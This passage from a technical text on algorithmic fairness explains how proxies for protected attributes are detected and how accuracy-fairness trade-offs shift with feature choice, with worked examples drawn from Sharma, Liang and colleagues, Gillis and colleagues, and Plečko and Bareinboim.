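Tschantz shows how this fails under *multicollinearity*, where features are so strongly correlated that a model can swap one for another. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical and both equal the outcome. *Ridge regression*, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, assigns a coefficient of about 1 to either feature alone, but about 0.5 to each when given both, because $0.5^2+0.5^2$ is smaller than $1^2+0^2$. An auditor who starts with $X_1$ sees its coefficient halve when $X_2$ is added, and concludes that $X_1$ was a proxy for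 $X_2$. Starting with $X_2$ leads to the opposite conclusion. The auditor can tell which is the proxy only by knowing what the features mean.

*Lasso regression* is even less stable. It penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the same whether the model splits the weight evenly between two features or puts it all on one. A small change in the data can move all the weight from one feature to the other, so a coefficient of zero does not show that a feature is harmless.

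Importance scores can mislead in the same way. If ridge regression spreads a total weight of 1 over ten copies of a proxy, each copy has a coefficient of 0.1 and ranks below an unrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.2. A score based on deleting one feature and retraining would be near zero for every copy, since the other nine can replace it. The auditor should therefore test related features as a block.

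### Four tests for proxies

**Pairwise correlation** is the quickest test and needs only one number per feature. It detects whether group membership steadily rises or falls as the feature increases. It misses $U$ and $V$, and can also miss a single feature whose middle values belong almost entirely to one group.

**Mutual information** measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the group:

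$$I(X;A)=\sum_{x,a}\Pr(x,a)\log\frac{\Pr(x,a)}{\Pr(x)\Pr(a)} .$$

It is zero only if the feature and the group are independent, so with enough data it can detect a relationship of any shape. However, $U$ and $V$ are each independent of the group, so each scores zero. Testing them as a pair would reveal the group, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 90 features there are 4,005 pairs and 117,480 sets of three.

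Mutual information is also an average, so it barely changes when one value of a feature identifies a few people as group members with near certainty. Sharma compared several measures on 10,000 artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to the group. The second column below gives the highest share of group members at either value of a yes-or-no feature, or in any tenth of the records when sorted by a numerical feature.

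| Artificial feature | Highest local share | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises gently with the feature | 31% | 0.17 | 0.014 |
| Membership rises steeply with the feature | 95% | 0.65 | 0.315 |
| Members concentrated in one range of values | 91% | 0.02 | 0.147 |
| Members concentrated at a value that 1% of people have | 92% | 0.19 | 0.014 |

The first and last features have the same mutual information, but only the last identifies some people's group almost with certainty.

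**Predicting the group from all the features** is the only one of the four tests that can detect a joint proxy without searching through combinations of features. The auditor trains a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the main model's inputs. Ceccon and colleagues score this classifier by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

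| Data set | Protected attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crimes | Race | 0.98 |
| Adult | Sex | 0.93 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.69 |
| Folktables (US census survey) | Race | 0.68 |

Researchers varied the strength of the proxies by repeatedly deleting the feature most correlated with the protected attribute and retraining the group classifier, until it did no better than chance. Label bias widened the equal opportunity gap less as the proxies became weaker.

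A low score shows only that the kind of classifier used could not predict the group well from the features. The figures above come from a linear model, which would have an AUC of 0.5 on $U$ and $V$, while a neural network could reach 1. The auditor should therefore use a classifier at least as flexible as the main model. The AUC is also an average, so it can be low even when the features make the group obvious for a small set of people. It doesn't show which features reveal the group. Ceccon and colleagues give no cut-off for when a score is too high.

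**The local test** looks for those obvious cases. Sharma divides a feature's values into regions and flags the feature if the share of group members in any region reaches a threshold

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the population. The number $B$ is the required strength of evidence, or *Bayes factor*: how many times more common the region must be among members than among others. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of membership in the population, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, by $B$ to give the odds in the region.

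With $B=19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for one that makes up a fifth, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for the smallest group, so almost no feature would count as a proxy for it.

An example in lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University shows why the group's size matters. Knowing that a person lives in a particular Maryland census tract lets you guess their race with 70% accuracy. If 70% of the tract belongs to one group, the Bayes factor is only about 1.6 when that group makes up 60% of the population, but about 37 when it makes up 6%.

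In the local test, the highest of many measured shares tends to be too high by chance, so Sharma recommends comparing the lower end of its confidence interval with the threshold. Lenders also often have to estimate race from names and addresses, which pulls the measured shares towards the average. A region that is truly 95% one group might appear to be 86%, so the threshold has to be lower too. This correction fails if the feature under test, such as a postcode, was also used to estimate race.

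The test checks one feature at a time, so $U$ and $V$ pass it. Sharma acknowledges that features below the threshold can still reveal the group jointly. An auditor can partly fix this by treating the group classifier's output as a feature and applying the local test to it on fresh data. This would flag $U$ and $V$ and also find small sets of people whose group is obvious.

Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace, funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. Upstart's interest matters because the user of the test chooses $B$, and a lender that sets $B$ high enough will find no proxies.

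Sharma proposes a repair that lets a lender keep a flagged feature after adding a correction computed from the other features. In tests on artificial data, every corrected proxy passed the local test. When the original feature was strongly predictive, the corrected version kept 68% to 90% of the original's improvement in predictions. But the lender's model also receives the features used to compute the correction. A flexible enough model can learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature, so the full set of features reveals the group exactly as well as before. The repair therefore turns a single proxy into a joint one, which the local test cannot detect.

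### Revealing the group and being used to do so

All four tests measure whether features can reveal the group, which Tschantz calls *capacity*. *Proxy use* also requires the model's decisions to depend on those features. A loan model that receives both $U$ and $V$ but ignores $V$ cannot use the pair to identify the group, even though a classifier trained on the same inputs would predict the group perfectly.

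To test whether a model uses a proxy, the auditor changes a person's inputs and checks whether the prediction changes. When several inputs act as a proxy jointly, the auditor has to change them together, as Yeom and colleagues do when they measure the influence of a whole component. They advise against setting the thresholds for association and influence much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

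Proxy use in this sense does not imply a disparity. In the experiment of Wang, Ustun and Calmon, the exact model with both features gives the groups similar predictions. On the log-odds scale, where this model is a weighted sum, the $X_2$ term has an association of 0.36 and an influence of about 1.4, both far above the suggested thresholds, but the association of the whole score is below 0.01. An auditor who found this proxy and ordered $X_1$ removed would make the disparity much larger.

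Establishing both capacity and use also doesn't show why a feature is useful. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result is associated with race, but a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia depends heavily on it because the allele causes the disease. Calling the test a proxy for race would be odd, however strong the association. Whether a feature predicts the outcome only because it reveals the group is a causal question, which none of these tests for proxies can answer.

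## How the frontier moves when features are added or removed

A frontier describes what classifiers can achieve with a given feature set, so adding or removing a feature produces a new frontier. The new frontier can lie far from the old one even when the feature does not improve the best unconstrained accuracy.

### Four frontiers for one population

In the two-score population, 400 of the 500 people in group 1 and 200 of the 500 in group 0 have a high score. The label is positive for 90% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers. The fairness measure is the demographic parity gap.

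Without any features, a classifier has to treat everyone alike. The frontier is then a single point at the 62% accuracy floor with no fairness gap, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

Now give the classifier the score. Let $h$ and $l$ be the probabilities of selecting a high scorer and a low scorer. The gap is

$$\big|(0.8h+0.2l)-(0.4h+0.6l)\big| = 0.4\,|h-l| .$$

The most accurate rule has $h=1$ and $l=0$, which gives 86% accuracy and a gap of 40 points. The gap is zero only when $h=l$, which means the classifier ignores the score. Accuracy at perfect fairness is therefore back at 62%, 24 points below that of the most accurate rule.

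Next, we add a proxy $Z$ that matches the group for 90% of people, whatever their score or label. $Z$ could be the side of the city where a person lives. The score and $Z$ together divide the population into four cells.

| Score and $Z$ | Group 1 | Group 0 | Changing the whole cell's decision | Correct decisions lost | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, $Z=1$ | 360 | 20 | Refuse 380 people | 304 | Narrows by 68 points |
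| High, $Z=0$ | 40 | 180 | Refuse 220 people | 176 | Widens by 28 points |
| Low, $Z=1$ | 90 | 30 | Select 120 people | 72 | Widens by 12 points |
| Low, $Z=0$ | 10 | 270 | Select 280 people | 168 | Narrows by 52 points |

Only the first and last rows help. Selecting people from the last row loses about 3.2 correct decisions for each point the gap narrows, while refusing people from the first row loses about 4.5. The best rule therefore uses the last row. Only 40 of the 52 points available there are needed, so the rule selects 40/52 of the cell, or about 215 people. This loses 129 correct decisions and leaves accuracy at 73.1%.

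With the group itself in place of $Z$, accuracy at perfect fairness is 74%, as calculated earlier.

| Feature set | Best accuracy, and its gap | Accuracy at perfect fairness | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, no gap | 62% | 0 points |
| Score | 86%, 40 points | 62% | 24 points |
| Score and proxy | 86%, 40 points | 73.1% | 12.9 points |
| Score and group | 86%, 40 points | 74% | 12 points |

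Among people with the same score, those with $Z=0$ and $Z=1$ are equally likely to have a positive label, so adding the proxy $Z$ leaves the best unconstrained accuracy at 86%. A developer who kept only the features that improve accuracy would drop $Z$. Yet including it nearly halves the accuracy lost by equalizing selection rates. Someone who saw only the curve for the score would attribute the full 24-point loss to the population, when about half of it comes from the choice of features.

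A weaker proxy helps less, but not in proportion. If $Z$ matched the group for 75% of people, its correlation with the group would be 0.5, and accuracy at perfect fairness would still be 71%. If $Z$ matched for 60% of people, that accuracy would be 63.2%, barely above the floor.

### A free point on a test

In that population, a trade-off exists whether or not the classifier uses group membership as a feature. Removing a feature can also create a trade-off where there was none.

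Suppose 500 people from each group take a test, and half of each group is qualified. Qualified people earn one point and unqualified people earn none. Everyone in group 1 gets an extra point, perhaps because the test drew on their schools' textbooks.

| Test score | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 qualified | nobody |
| 1 | 250 unqualified | 250 qualified |
| 0 | nobody | 250 unqualified |

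A classifier that receives only the score can correctly classify everyone with a 2 or a 0, but only half of the people with a 1, so its best accuracy is 75%. If it rejects the people with a 1, it selects half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. If it selects them, it selects all of group 1 and half of group 0. The gap in selection rates is 50 percentage points in both cases. To close the gap, the classifier has to select people with a 2 and people with a 0 at the same rate, which lowers accuracy to 50%.

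A classifier that also receives each person's group can subtract the free point. It then classifies everyone correctly, and because half of each group is qualified, it selects both groups at the same rate.

| Feature set | Best accuracy, and its gap | Accuracy at perfect fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75%, 50 points | 50% |
| Score and a proxy that matches the group 90% of the time | 95%, 10 points | 90% |
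| Score and group | 100%, no gap | 100% |

Statisticians know this effect as omitted-variable bias. Writing $T$ for the test score, the label here is exactly $Y=T-A$. A linear regression that leaves out $A$ gives $T$ a coefficient of

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}=1-\frac{0.25}{0.5}=0.5$$

instead of 1. It predicts an average of 0.75 for group 1 and 0.25 for group 0, although the true average is 0.5 in both. Leaving out the group makes the model treat the free point as evidence of qualification.

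Checking features one at a time would not reveal the problem, because group membership has zero correlation with the label and so looks useless as a predictor on its own.

The trade-off also depends on the fairness measure. Selecting everyone with at least one point gives both groups a true positive rate of 100% at 75% accuracy, so the score alone produces no trade-off under equal opportunity, even though this rule also selects every unqualified person in group 1.

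### The rule for a designer who controls the classifier

In both examples, the curve with more features is at least as good everywhere as the curve with fewer. This holds in general. Any classifier that uses the features $X$ is also a classifier that uses $X$ and a new feature $W$ but ignores $W$. The larger feature set therefore keeps every old option, and the smallest gap at each required accuracy $\psi$ satisfies

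$$\tau_{X,W}(\psi)\le\tau_X(\psi).$$

If the designer controls the classifier, adding features never worsens the best-possible frontier, whatever the fairness measure. The same is true of a model-class frontier if the model can ignore the new feature, as a linear model does by setting the feature's coefficient to zero.

The rule applies to the curve but not to the accuracy given up for fairness. Adding the score to an empty feature set raised that loss from 0 to 24 points, even though accuracy did not fall at any gap.

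A new feature can improve a group-blind frontier under demographic parity by helping to predict either the label or the group. If it does neither, given the features already in use, the frontier does not move. The score in the first example helps predict both, while $Z$ helps predict only the group. An analyst who measures a feature's value by the accuracy of an unconstrained model can therefore miss most of its effect on the frontier.

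A feature can also be partly removed. In Sharma's example, a lender's data on the length of credit history acts as a proxy for age. The lender could trim the values so that they no longer reveal age but still help predict repayment. Since the trimmed feature is computed from the original, the frontier with the trimmed feature can't be better than the one with the full feature, or worse than the one without it.

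The benefit of using group membership as a feature varies across real data sets. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* estimates it by training a generator to produce a million artificial records from each data set, dividing them into 256 cells, and finding the best fair classifier for those cells. On the Adult census data, requiring equal accuracy and equal false positive rates in both groups lowered accuracy by 3 points more when the classifier could not use group membership than when it could. The difference was 10 points on law students' records. These figures apply to one strict pair of requirements, and features more detailed than the 256 cells might predict group membership better and reduce the difference.

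### Small samples and biased labels

The rule assumes that the designer knows the population. With only a sample, each extra feature adds to what the designer must estimate, and Fallah and colleagues show that sampling error distorts the estimated frontier. In ordinary least-squares regression, the excess error from estimation grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so going from 10 features to 20 on the same sample roughly doubles it. Adding a useless feature therefore tends to make predictions for new people worse.

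The rule also holds only for the label used to measure accuracy. If that label is biased, adding a proxy can improve the measured frontier while making the decisions worse. Suppose each group has 500 people, 250 of whom would do a job well, and one feature identifies them perfectly. Past managers hired all 250 in group 1 but only 100 of the 250 in group 0, and hired nobody else.

| Feature set | Accuracy against the files | Accuracy against true ability | Demographic parity gap |
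|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 85% | 100% | 0 points |
| Ability and a proxy that matches the group 90% of the time | 87% | 75% | 40 points |

When ability is the only feature, the most accurate rule hires all capable people, because 70% of them were hired in the files. Adding the proxy lets the classifier pick out capable people who probably belong to group 0. Managers hired only 46% of these people, so the rule that best fits the files rejects them all.

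In their 2025 experiments, Ceccon and colleagues tested both deleting proxies and strengthening them by adding a noisy copy of the protected attribute to the features. They also removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept the group in the test data. This underrepresentation mattered less than researchers usually assume, and combinations of proxies and label bias could be far more harmful. A plausible reason is that a model trained on one group still works for another if the features mean the same thing in both, whereas a model trained on biased labels learns the bias directly.

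Deleting proxies is therefore a more reasonable precaution when the labels are suspect. If the labels are sound and the designer wants a fair result, deleting proxies discards information that could have helped.

### Error-rate frontiers and group skew

In *Algorithm Design* (2024), Liang, Lu and colleagues ask which feature sets create a conflict between accuracy and fairness. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version in May 2026.

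They plot one group's error rate against the other's. One pair of error rates dominates another if neither group's error is higher and the difference between them is no larger, with at least one strictly better. Their frontier is the set of pairs that no other pair dominates. It includes the best choice for anyone whose preferences respect this ordering, such as a designer who minimises total errors, minimises the larger error rate, or cares mainly about the difference.

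The frontier's shape depends on the best rule for group 1 and the best rule for group 0. The features are *skewed* towards a group if that group has lower error than the other under its own best rule and no higher error under the other group's best rule. Otherwise the features are *balanced*. When the classifier receives only the score, the features are skewed in one of the two examples and balanced in the other.

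| Example | Errors in groups 1 and 0 under group 1's best rule | Errors under group 0's best rule | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-score population | 12% and 16% | 12% and 16% | Skewed towards group 1 |
| Free point | 0% and 50% | 50% and 0% | Balanced |

With balanced features, fairness never requires making both groups worse off. In the free-point example, the classifier can toss a coin for each person with one point, which gives both groups an error rate of 25% and keeps overall accuracy at its maximum of 75%.

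With skewed features, part of the frontier slopes the other way, and narrowing the difference there raises both groups' errors. In the two-score population, the most accurate way to equalise the error rates using only the score is to refuse all the low scorers and one eighth of the high scorers. This raises group 1's error from 12% to 20% and group 0's from 16% to 20%.

Some people might choose such a rule. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisman and colleagues in which 31% of subjects preferred a more equal division of payoffs even when it left everyone with less. Liang and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are right.

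If the classifier can use group membership, it can refuse 25 high scorers in group 1 without changing its decisions for group 0. Both groups then have an error rate of 16%, and overall accuracy is 84% instead of 80%. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when a classifier can use group membership freely, the group with the higher error keeps its lowest achievable error at every point on the frontier, and any loss of accuracy falls on the other group.

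Their main result on bans follows from the same distinction. Under mild conditions, excluding group membership makes every designer strictly worse off if and only if the other features are strictly balanced, meaning that under the rule that is best for either group, that group has a strictly lower error than the other. The free-point score meets this condition, and adding group membership reduces both error rates to zero. In the two-score population, which does not meet it, a designer who minimises total errors would choose error rates of 12% and 16% with or without group membership, so a ban does not make that designer worse off.

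Skew is likely when the features describe one group more accurately than the other, for example when high-income patients have more complete medical records. Balance is likely when a feature means different things in different groups. For example, frequent changes of address might suggest promotions among high earners and evictions among low earners, so a rule that predicts well for one group will predict poorly for the other.

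### When someone else chooses the classifier

A regulator often controls which features a company may use but not what the company does with them. If the company cares only about accuracy, giving it more information can make the regulator worse off.

Liang and colleagues construct a case in which half of each group has a positive label. A test identifies the label perfectly in group $r$ but is right only 60% of the time in group $b$. Without the test, a company can only guess, so the error rate is 50% in both groups; with it, the error rate falls to 0% in group $r$ and 40% in group $b$. A regulator who puts enough weight on equality would rather ban the test. Disclosing only part of the test's information, without regard to group, would not help, because any information from this test is more useful for predicting labels in group $r$.

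The answer changes if the regulator can use the group when deciding what to disclose. It can then add noise to the results of group $r$ until both groups have a 40% error rate. The error rates are then as equal as under the ban, but lower for both groups.

Liang and colleagues generalise this by letting a regulator delete a feature, coarsen it or add noise to it, and do so differently for each group. Completely banning a feature other than group membership is then worse for every regulator, provided that the feature changes the best decision for at least one person in each group. In their application to university admissions, a university that could consider race and adjust how it used test scores had no reason in this model to discard the scores. Now that the US Supreme Court has barred the use of race, a university that cares enough about equality may have a reason to ignore them. The model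 leaves out fixed class sizes and unequal access to testing, so this result is a possible side effect of the ruling, not a prediction of what universities will do.

The two-score population works the same way under demographic parity. A company that wants only accuracy selects the high scorers and ignores the proxy $Z$, so the proxy brings no benefit. A regulator could ban the score, which would close the gap but lower accuracy to 62%. Or it could relabel a random two thirds of group 0's low scorers as high before giving the company the scores. The company would then see 800 "high" scorers, 72.5% of them with a positive label, and would select them all. This would give 74% accuracy and no gap, even though the company never receives group membership.

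*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* describes banks where a compliance team holds the protected attributes and a second team builds models without them. It tests whether the compliance team could transform the features so that they reveal nothing about a person's group. This was possible in most cases. A classifier that was already fair typically lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy or less, although the largest average loss was 6 points.

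These small losses come on top of any accuracy already lost to the fairness requirement. Any classifier built on features that are independent of the group has equal selection rates across groups, so removing the group's signal imposes demographic parity. That explains why the method performed poorly when the requirement was equal accuracy and equalized odds, which allow selection rates to differ.

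### Two healthcare data sets

Liang and colleagues apply their test for skew to two collections of American patient records. The first, from Obermeyer and colleagues, has 48,784 observations of Black and white patients. Its features include chronic illnesses, past costs, test results and medication. The task is to predict which patients will have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. The second, from Strack and colleagues, has 101,766 observations of patients with diabetes. The task is to predict readmission to hospital, and the groups are men and women.

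For each group, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to minimise that group's errors. They then measured both groups' errors on held-out records.

| Data set | Errors under the first group's best rule | Errors under the second group's best rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | Black 4.2%, white 1.9% | Black 4.9%, white 1.8% | Skewed towards white patients |
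| Readmission | Women 39.3%, men 39.4% | Women 39.3%, men 39.3% | Approximately balanced |

The skew in the first data set is statistically significant ($p<0.0001$). The frontier for linear classifiers consisted mainly of points where narrowing the difference between the groups raised both groups' errors. The second data set showed almost no trade-off, because one rule worked equally well for men and women.

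A ban on features would also work differently in the two cases. For readmission, a regulator could reach any point on the frontier by restricting the features. For chronic illness, the regulator could not reach the most equal point, because a hospital that wanted accuracy would do better to ignore the altered features and treat all patients alike.

Letting the algorithm use group membership made little difference to designers who cared only about total errors or only about the difference between groups. It helped those who cared about both. Debates about race in medical algorithms tend to set total accuracy against equality, but in these data, using race did little for either goal on its own.

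The first result needs some caution because so few patients have the predicted outcome. A rule that predicts the outcome for nobody is wrong for about 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients, and this 4-point difference reflects only the base rates. Using the features reduces the difference to between 2.3 and 3.1 points. The data are skewed in the sense the theorem requires, but this doesn't show that the records describe Black patients less accurately than white patients.

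### When a person makes the final decision

Even when an algorithm is group-blind, a decision can still depend on group membership if the person making the final decision knows the group. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, study a decision-maker who combines an algorithm's prediction with prior beliefs.

In their simple example, two groups of equal size have average outcomes that truly differ by $\Delta$, and the decision-maker expects them to differ by $\delta$. A group-blind tool reports one average for everyone. That average carries no information about the difference, so the person's decisions still differ by $\delta$ however much data the tool has. A group-aware tool reports a separate average for each group, and the expected difference in decisions becomes

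$$w\Delta+(1-w)\delta,\qquad w=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+2\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of training records, $\sigma^2$ the variance of individual outcomes, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the person's beliefs about each group's average. If the groups are truly equal, the person expects a difference of 10 points, and $w$ is 0.8, the group-aware tool reduces the disparity from 10 points to 2. If the algorithm decided alone, the group-blind version would have no disparity at all, so putting a biased person in charge can reverse the ranking.

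Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants estimated people's scores on a mathematics test from their age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. Some participants saw an average for men and women combined, and others saw separate averages. Those who saw the combined average rated women below men overall, although women had done better. Among those who saw separate averages, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero.

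Participants misjudged how education and age relate to mathematics scores among women and men. This differed slightly from the cause in the model, since they did not rate women below men with the same profile. Gillis and colleagues call the results preliminary, and estimating test scores for a payment is very different from deciding on bail. But the experiment gives a reason to measure disparity in the final decisions, since an audit of the algorithm alone would have favoured the version that led to more unequal judgements.

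### Reaching parity through proxies

If the law forbids using the group at decision time, a developer can still train a group-blind model to have equal selection rates, as the proxy in the two-score population shows. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova criticised this approach, which they called *disparate learning processes*, in 2018. They showed that when other features are correlated with the group, such a model still treats the groups differently through those features. When the features only partly reveal the group, the model also discriminates among members of the same group. In general, it loses more accuracy than separate thresholds would for the same parity.

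The second problem can be severe when the proxy is weak. When $Z$ matches the group for only 60% of people, the best group-blind rule with no gap selects every low scorer with $Z=0$ and refuses 120 of the 320 high scorers with $Z=1$. Within group 0, it refuses 30 people who each have a 90% chance of a positive label and selects 180 who each have a 20% chance. The 30 are refused because they live in the part of the city associated with the other group. The group-aware rule refuses no high scorer in either group, and its accuracy is 74%, compared with 63.2% for the group-blind rule.

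*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes the same pattern among applicants in computer science. A group-blind model reaches parity by favouring applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in subfields with more men, such as machine learning. This correction, meant to help women, puts a woman who applies to work on machine learning at a disadvantage. The paper warns that the model may deepen the imbalance it was supposed to reduce once applicants respond to these incentives.

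Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova conclude that openly treating the groups differently is better than doing so through proxies, but the open version may be illegal. A lender that may not set different thresholds by race must choose among group-blind rules, so the accuracy it could reach on the group-aware frontier should not guide its decision. If it equalizes selection rates, its accuracy is 73.1% with a 90% proxy, less than a percentage point below the group-aware rule, and 62% without the proxy.

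That reply holds only if using the proxy is lawful, which is also uncertain. Sharma notes that a model trained on features that carry the same information as the protected attribute can be argued to treat people differently by group. A lender would have difficulty defending the proxy in the two-score population, because $Z$ does not improve the prediction of anyone's label and the only reason to keep it is that it reveals the group.

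## Deciding which features may count and reporting the result

A feature can help predict repayment and also reveal an applicant's race. *APPENDIX B Examples of Discrimination* (2025), from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an American advocacy group, describes a 2020 investigation of the lender Upstart by the Student Borrower Protection Center. The investigation found that Upstart's AI model would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, almost $3,500 more for a five-year, $30,000 loan than a similar graduate of New York University. According to NCLC, the model used neither race nor proxies for race. But something tied to the college changed the price, and a college may affect a graduate's earnings, reveal the graduate's race, or do both.

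Loan records alone can't show why scores differ between groups. In the two-score population, 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have a high score. This could be because employers discriminated against group 0 and the score reflects income, or because group 0 is younger and scores rise with age. Both histories can produce the same 1,000 records, and therefore the same frontier for every feature set, but many people would object more strongly to the score in the first case. Even people who knew the true history could still disagree about whether a lender may rely on incomes lowered by other people's discrimination.

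Deciding which features may count takes judgement even with a definition of a proxy. Sharma traces one definition to the US Federal Reserve, which counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. The side of the city, $Z$, meets that definition in the two-score population. The college an applicant attended would not meet it if college predicted repayment mostly through race and slightly through earnings, so a lender could defend almost any feature that has a little predictive power of its own. Convention also matters, since Sharma reports general agreement that lenders may use credit scores even though the scores clearly differ between demographic groups.

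### Choosing the permitted causes

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn this judgement into an explicit choice. They list the causal paths from the protected attribute to the prediction and mark each one as permitted or forbidden. Forbidding every path gives demographic parity, while permitting every path gives *predictive parity*, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups. Most real policies would fall between the two. In their account, which paths to permit is usually a social and legal decision, and the data then show what it implies.

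Even when a path is permitted, a model should not exaggerate its effect. Suppose differences in education make men's average salary $1,000 higher than women's. If education is a permitted path, the predictions may reproduce that $1,000 difference but should not increase it to $2,000.

In Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, the same researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses when it closes each path. They sort the paths into three effects, shown here for an employer that predicts salaries:

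- **Direct effect:** the change in the average prediction if the model treated everyone as a man instead of a woman, while education and job history stayed as they would be for women.
- **Indirect effect:** the further change if education and job history also became what they would be for men. Variables that group membership influences in this way are called *mediators*.
- **Spurious effect:** the part of the gap that comes from variables that differ between the groups for other reasons. Age is an example if the men in the data happen to be older. Such variables are called *confounders*.

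With $W_a$ for the mediators that people would have as members of group $a$, the first two effects are

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb E[\hat Y(1,W_0)]-\mathbb E[\hat Y(0,W_0)],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb E[\hat Y(1,W_1)]-\mathbb E[\hat Y(1,W_0)].$$

The three effects add up to the gap between the groups' average predictions.

### A linear example

Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, with equal numbers of each. Let $W$ be a person's job grade, and let $Y$ be their salary above a fixed base, in thousands of dollars. Plečko and Bareinboim's example has no confounders:

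$$W=\beta A+\varepsilon_W,\qquad Y=\alpha A+\gamma W+\varepsilon_Y .$$

The two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent random noise. If $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and both noise variances equal 1, men earn $1,000 more than women in the same grade, and another $1,000 more on average because they hold higher grades.

| Effects removed | Prediction | Average squared error | Gap in average prediction |
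|---|---|---|---|
| None | $A+W$ | 1 | 2 |
| Direct | $W$ | 1.5 | 1 |
| Indirect | $A$ | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 4 | 0 |

(The published formula halves one term by mistake, which would make the last error 3.5.)

Part of the rise in error is unrelated to fairness. The last rule predicts the base salary for everyone, although the average salary is $1,000 higher. Adding the error-minimizing constant to each rule's predictions lowers the four errors to 1, 1.25, 2.25 and 3 and leaves the gaps unchanged.

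Deleting the group from the data is different from removing its direct effect. If the employer drops $A$ and refits the model, the coefficient on job grade rises from 1 to 1.2 because grade now partly stands in for sex. The gap is then 1.2 instead of 1. Job grade is both a legitimate qualification and a proxy in this model, and the extra 0.2 measures its use as a proxy.

A rule can also close the gap without closing the paths. The rule $1+W-A$ compares each person's grade with the average for their own sex. It has no gap because its direct effect of $-1$ cancels an indirect effect of $+1$. It treats a man and a woman in the same grade differently so that the averages come out equal. Its squared error is 2, lower than the 3 of the best linear rule with no direct or indirect effect. It would therefore look better than that rule on a plot showing only accuracy and the gap, even though this kind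 of rule gets organisations into legal trouble.

### Attributing the lost accuracy

The *path-specific excess loss* is the increase in error from removing one more effect. If $\hat Y^S$ is the best predictor with the effects in $S$ removed, and $S'$ contains one more effect, it is

$$\mathrm{PSEL}(S\to S')=\mathbb E\big[L(\hat Y^{S'},Y)\big]-\mathbb E\big[L(\hat Y^{S},Y)\big],$$

where $L$ is any measure of error. In the table above, removing both effects raises the error by 3, but each effect's share depends on which one goes first.

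| Order of removal | Loss from the direct effect | Loss from the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct first | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Indirect first | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1 | 2 |

The order matters because a predictor that ignores both effects underestimates men's salaries for two reasons, and the square of the combined error is larger than the sum of the separate squared errors. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average over all orders, of which there are six when all three effects are present. They prove that this average equals the *Shapley value*, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors.

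They then divide the average reduction in the gap by the average excess loss to get the *causal fairness-utility ratio*. Its absolute value is 1 for the direct effect and 0.5 for the indirect effect, so removing the direct effect closes twice as much of the gap per unit of excess loss.

Averaging makes the shares independent of the order, but for an organisation that plans to remove only the direct effect, the relevant figure is the error increase of 0.5 at the first step, not the average of 1. A high ratio indicates only that closing a path loses little accuracy, which is no reason to consider the path unfair.

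### The census salary analysis

Real data rarely follow a linear formula, so Plečko and Bareinboim train neural networks with a penalty for any effect that differs from its target. For an effect they want to remove, the target is zero. For any other effect, the target is its size in the real outcome. After each round of training, they use held-out data to test whether any effect differs significantly from its target. If one does, they raise the penalty weight, and otherwise they lower it, halving the range of possible weights each time. In a small sample, a network can pass this test even if a sizeable effect remains.

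They applied the method to salaries in US Census Bureau data from 2018, imagining a government team that wants to set pay for new employees. Sex was the protected attribute. Age, race and nationality were the confounders, and marital and family status, education and information about the job were the mediators. The networks predicted the logarithm of yearly salary, and their accuracy was measured by root-mean-square error.

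Removing any one of the three effects did not reduce the error, and the indirect effect had the largest excess loss. Removing the direct or the indirect effect narrowed the gap substantially, but the direct effect had the best ratio, so the imagined team chose to remove only that one. Men and women with the same recorded education, family status and job would then receive similar predictions, but differences in those variables would still affect pay.

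On the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, the ranking was different. Here the measure of accuracy was the AUC.

| Effect removed | Loss of AUC | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Negligible | Not reported in the text |
| Indirect, through criminal record and current charge | About 12% | 5% |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 6% | 3% |

The spurious effect narrowly had the best ratio. The indirect path includes the number of prior offences, which may reflect both a person's behaviour and how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. The analysis puts both in the same path, so it can't show how much accuracy would remain if a court used only the part that reflects behaviour.

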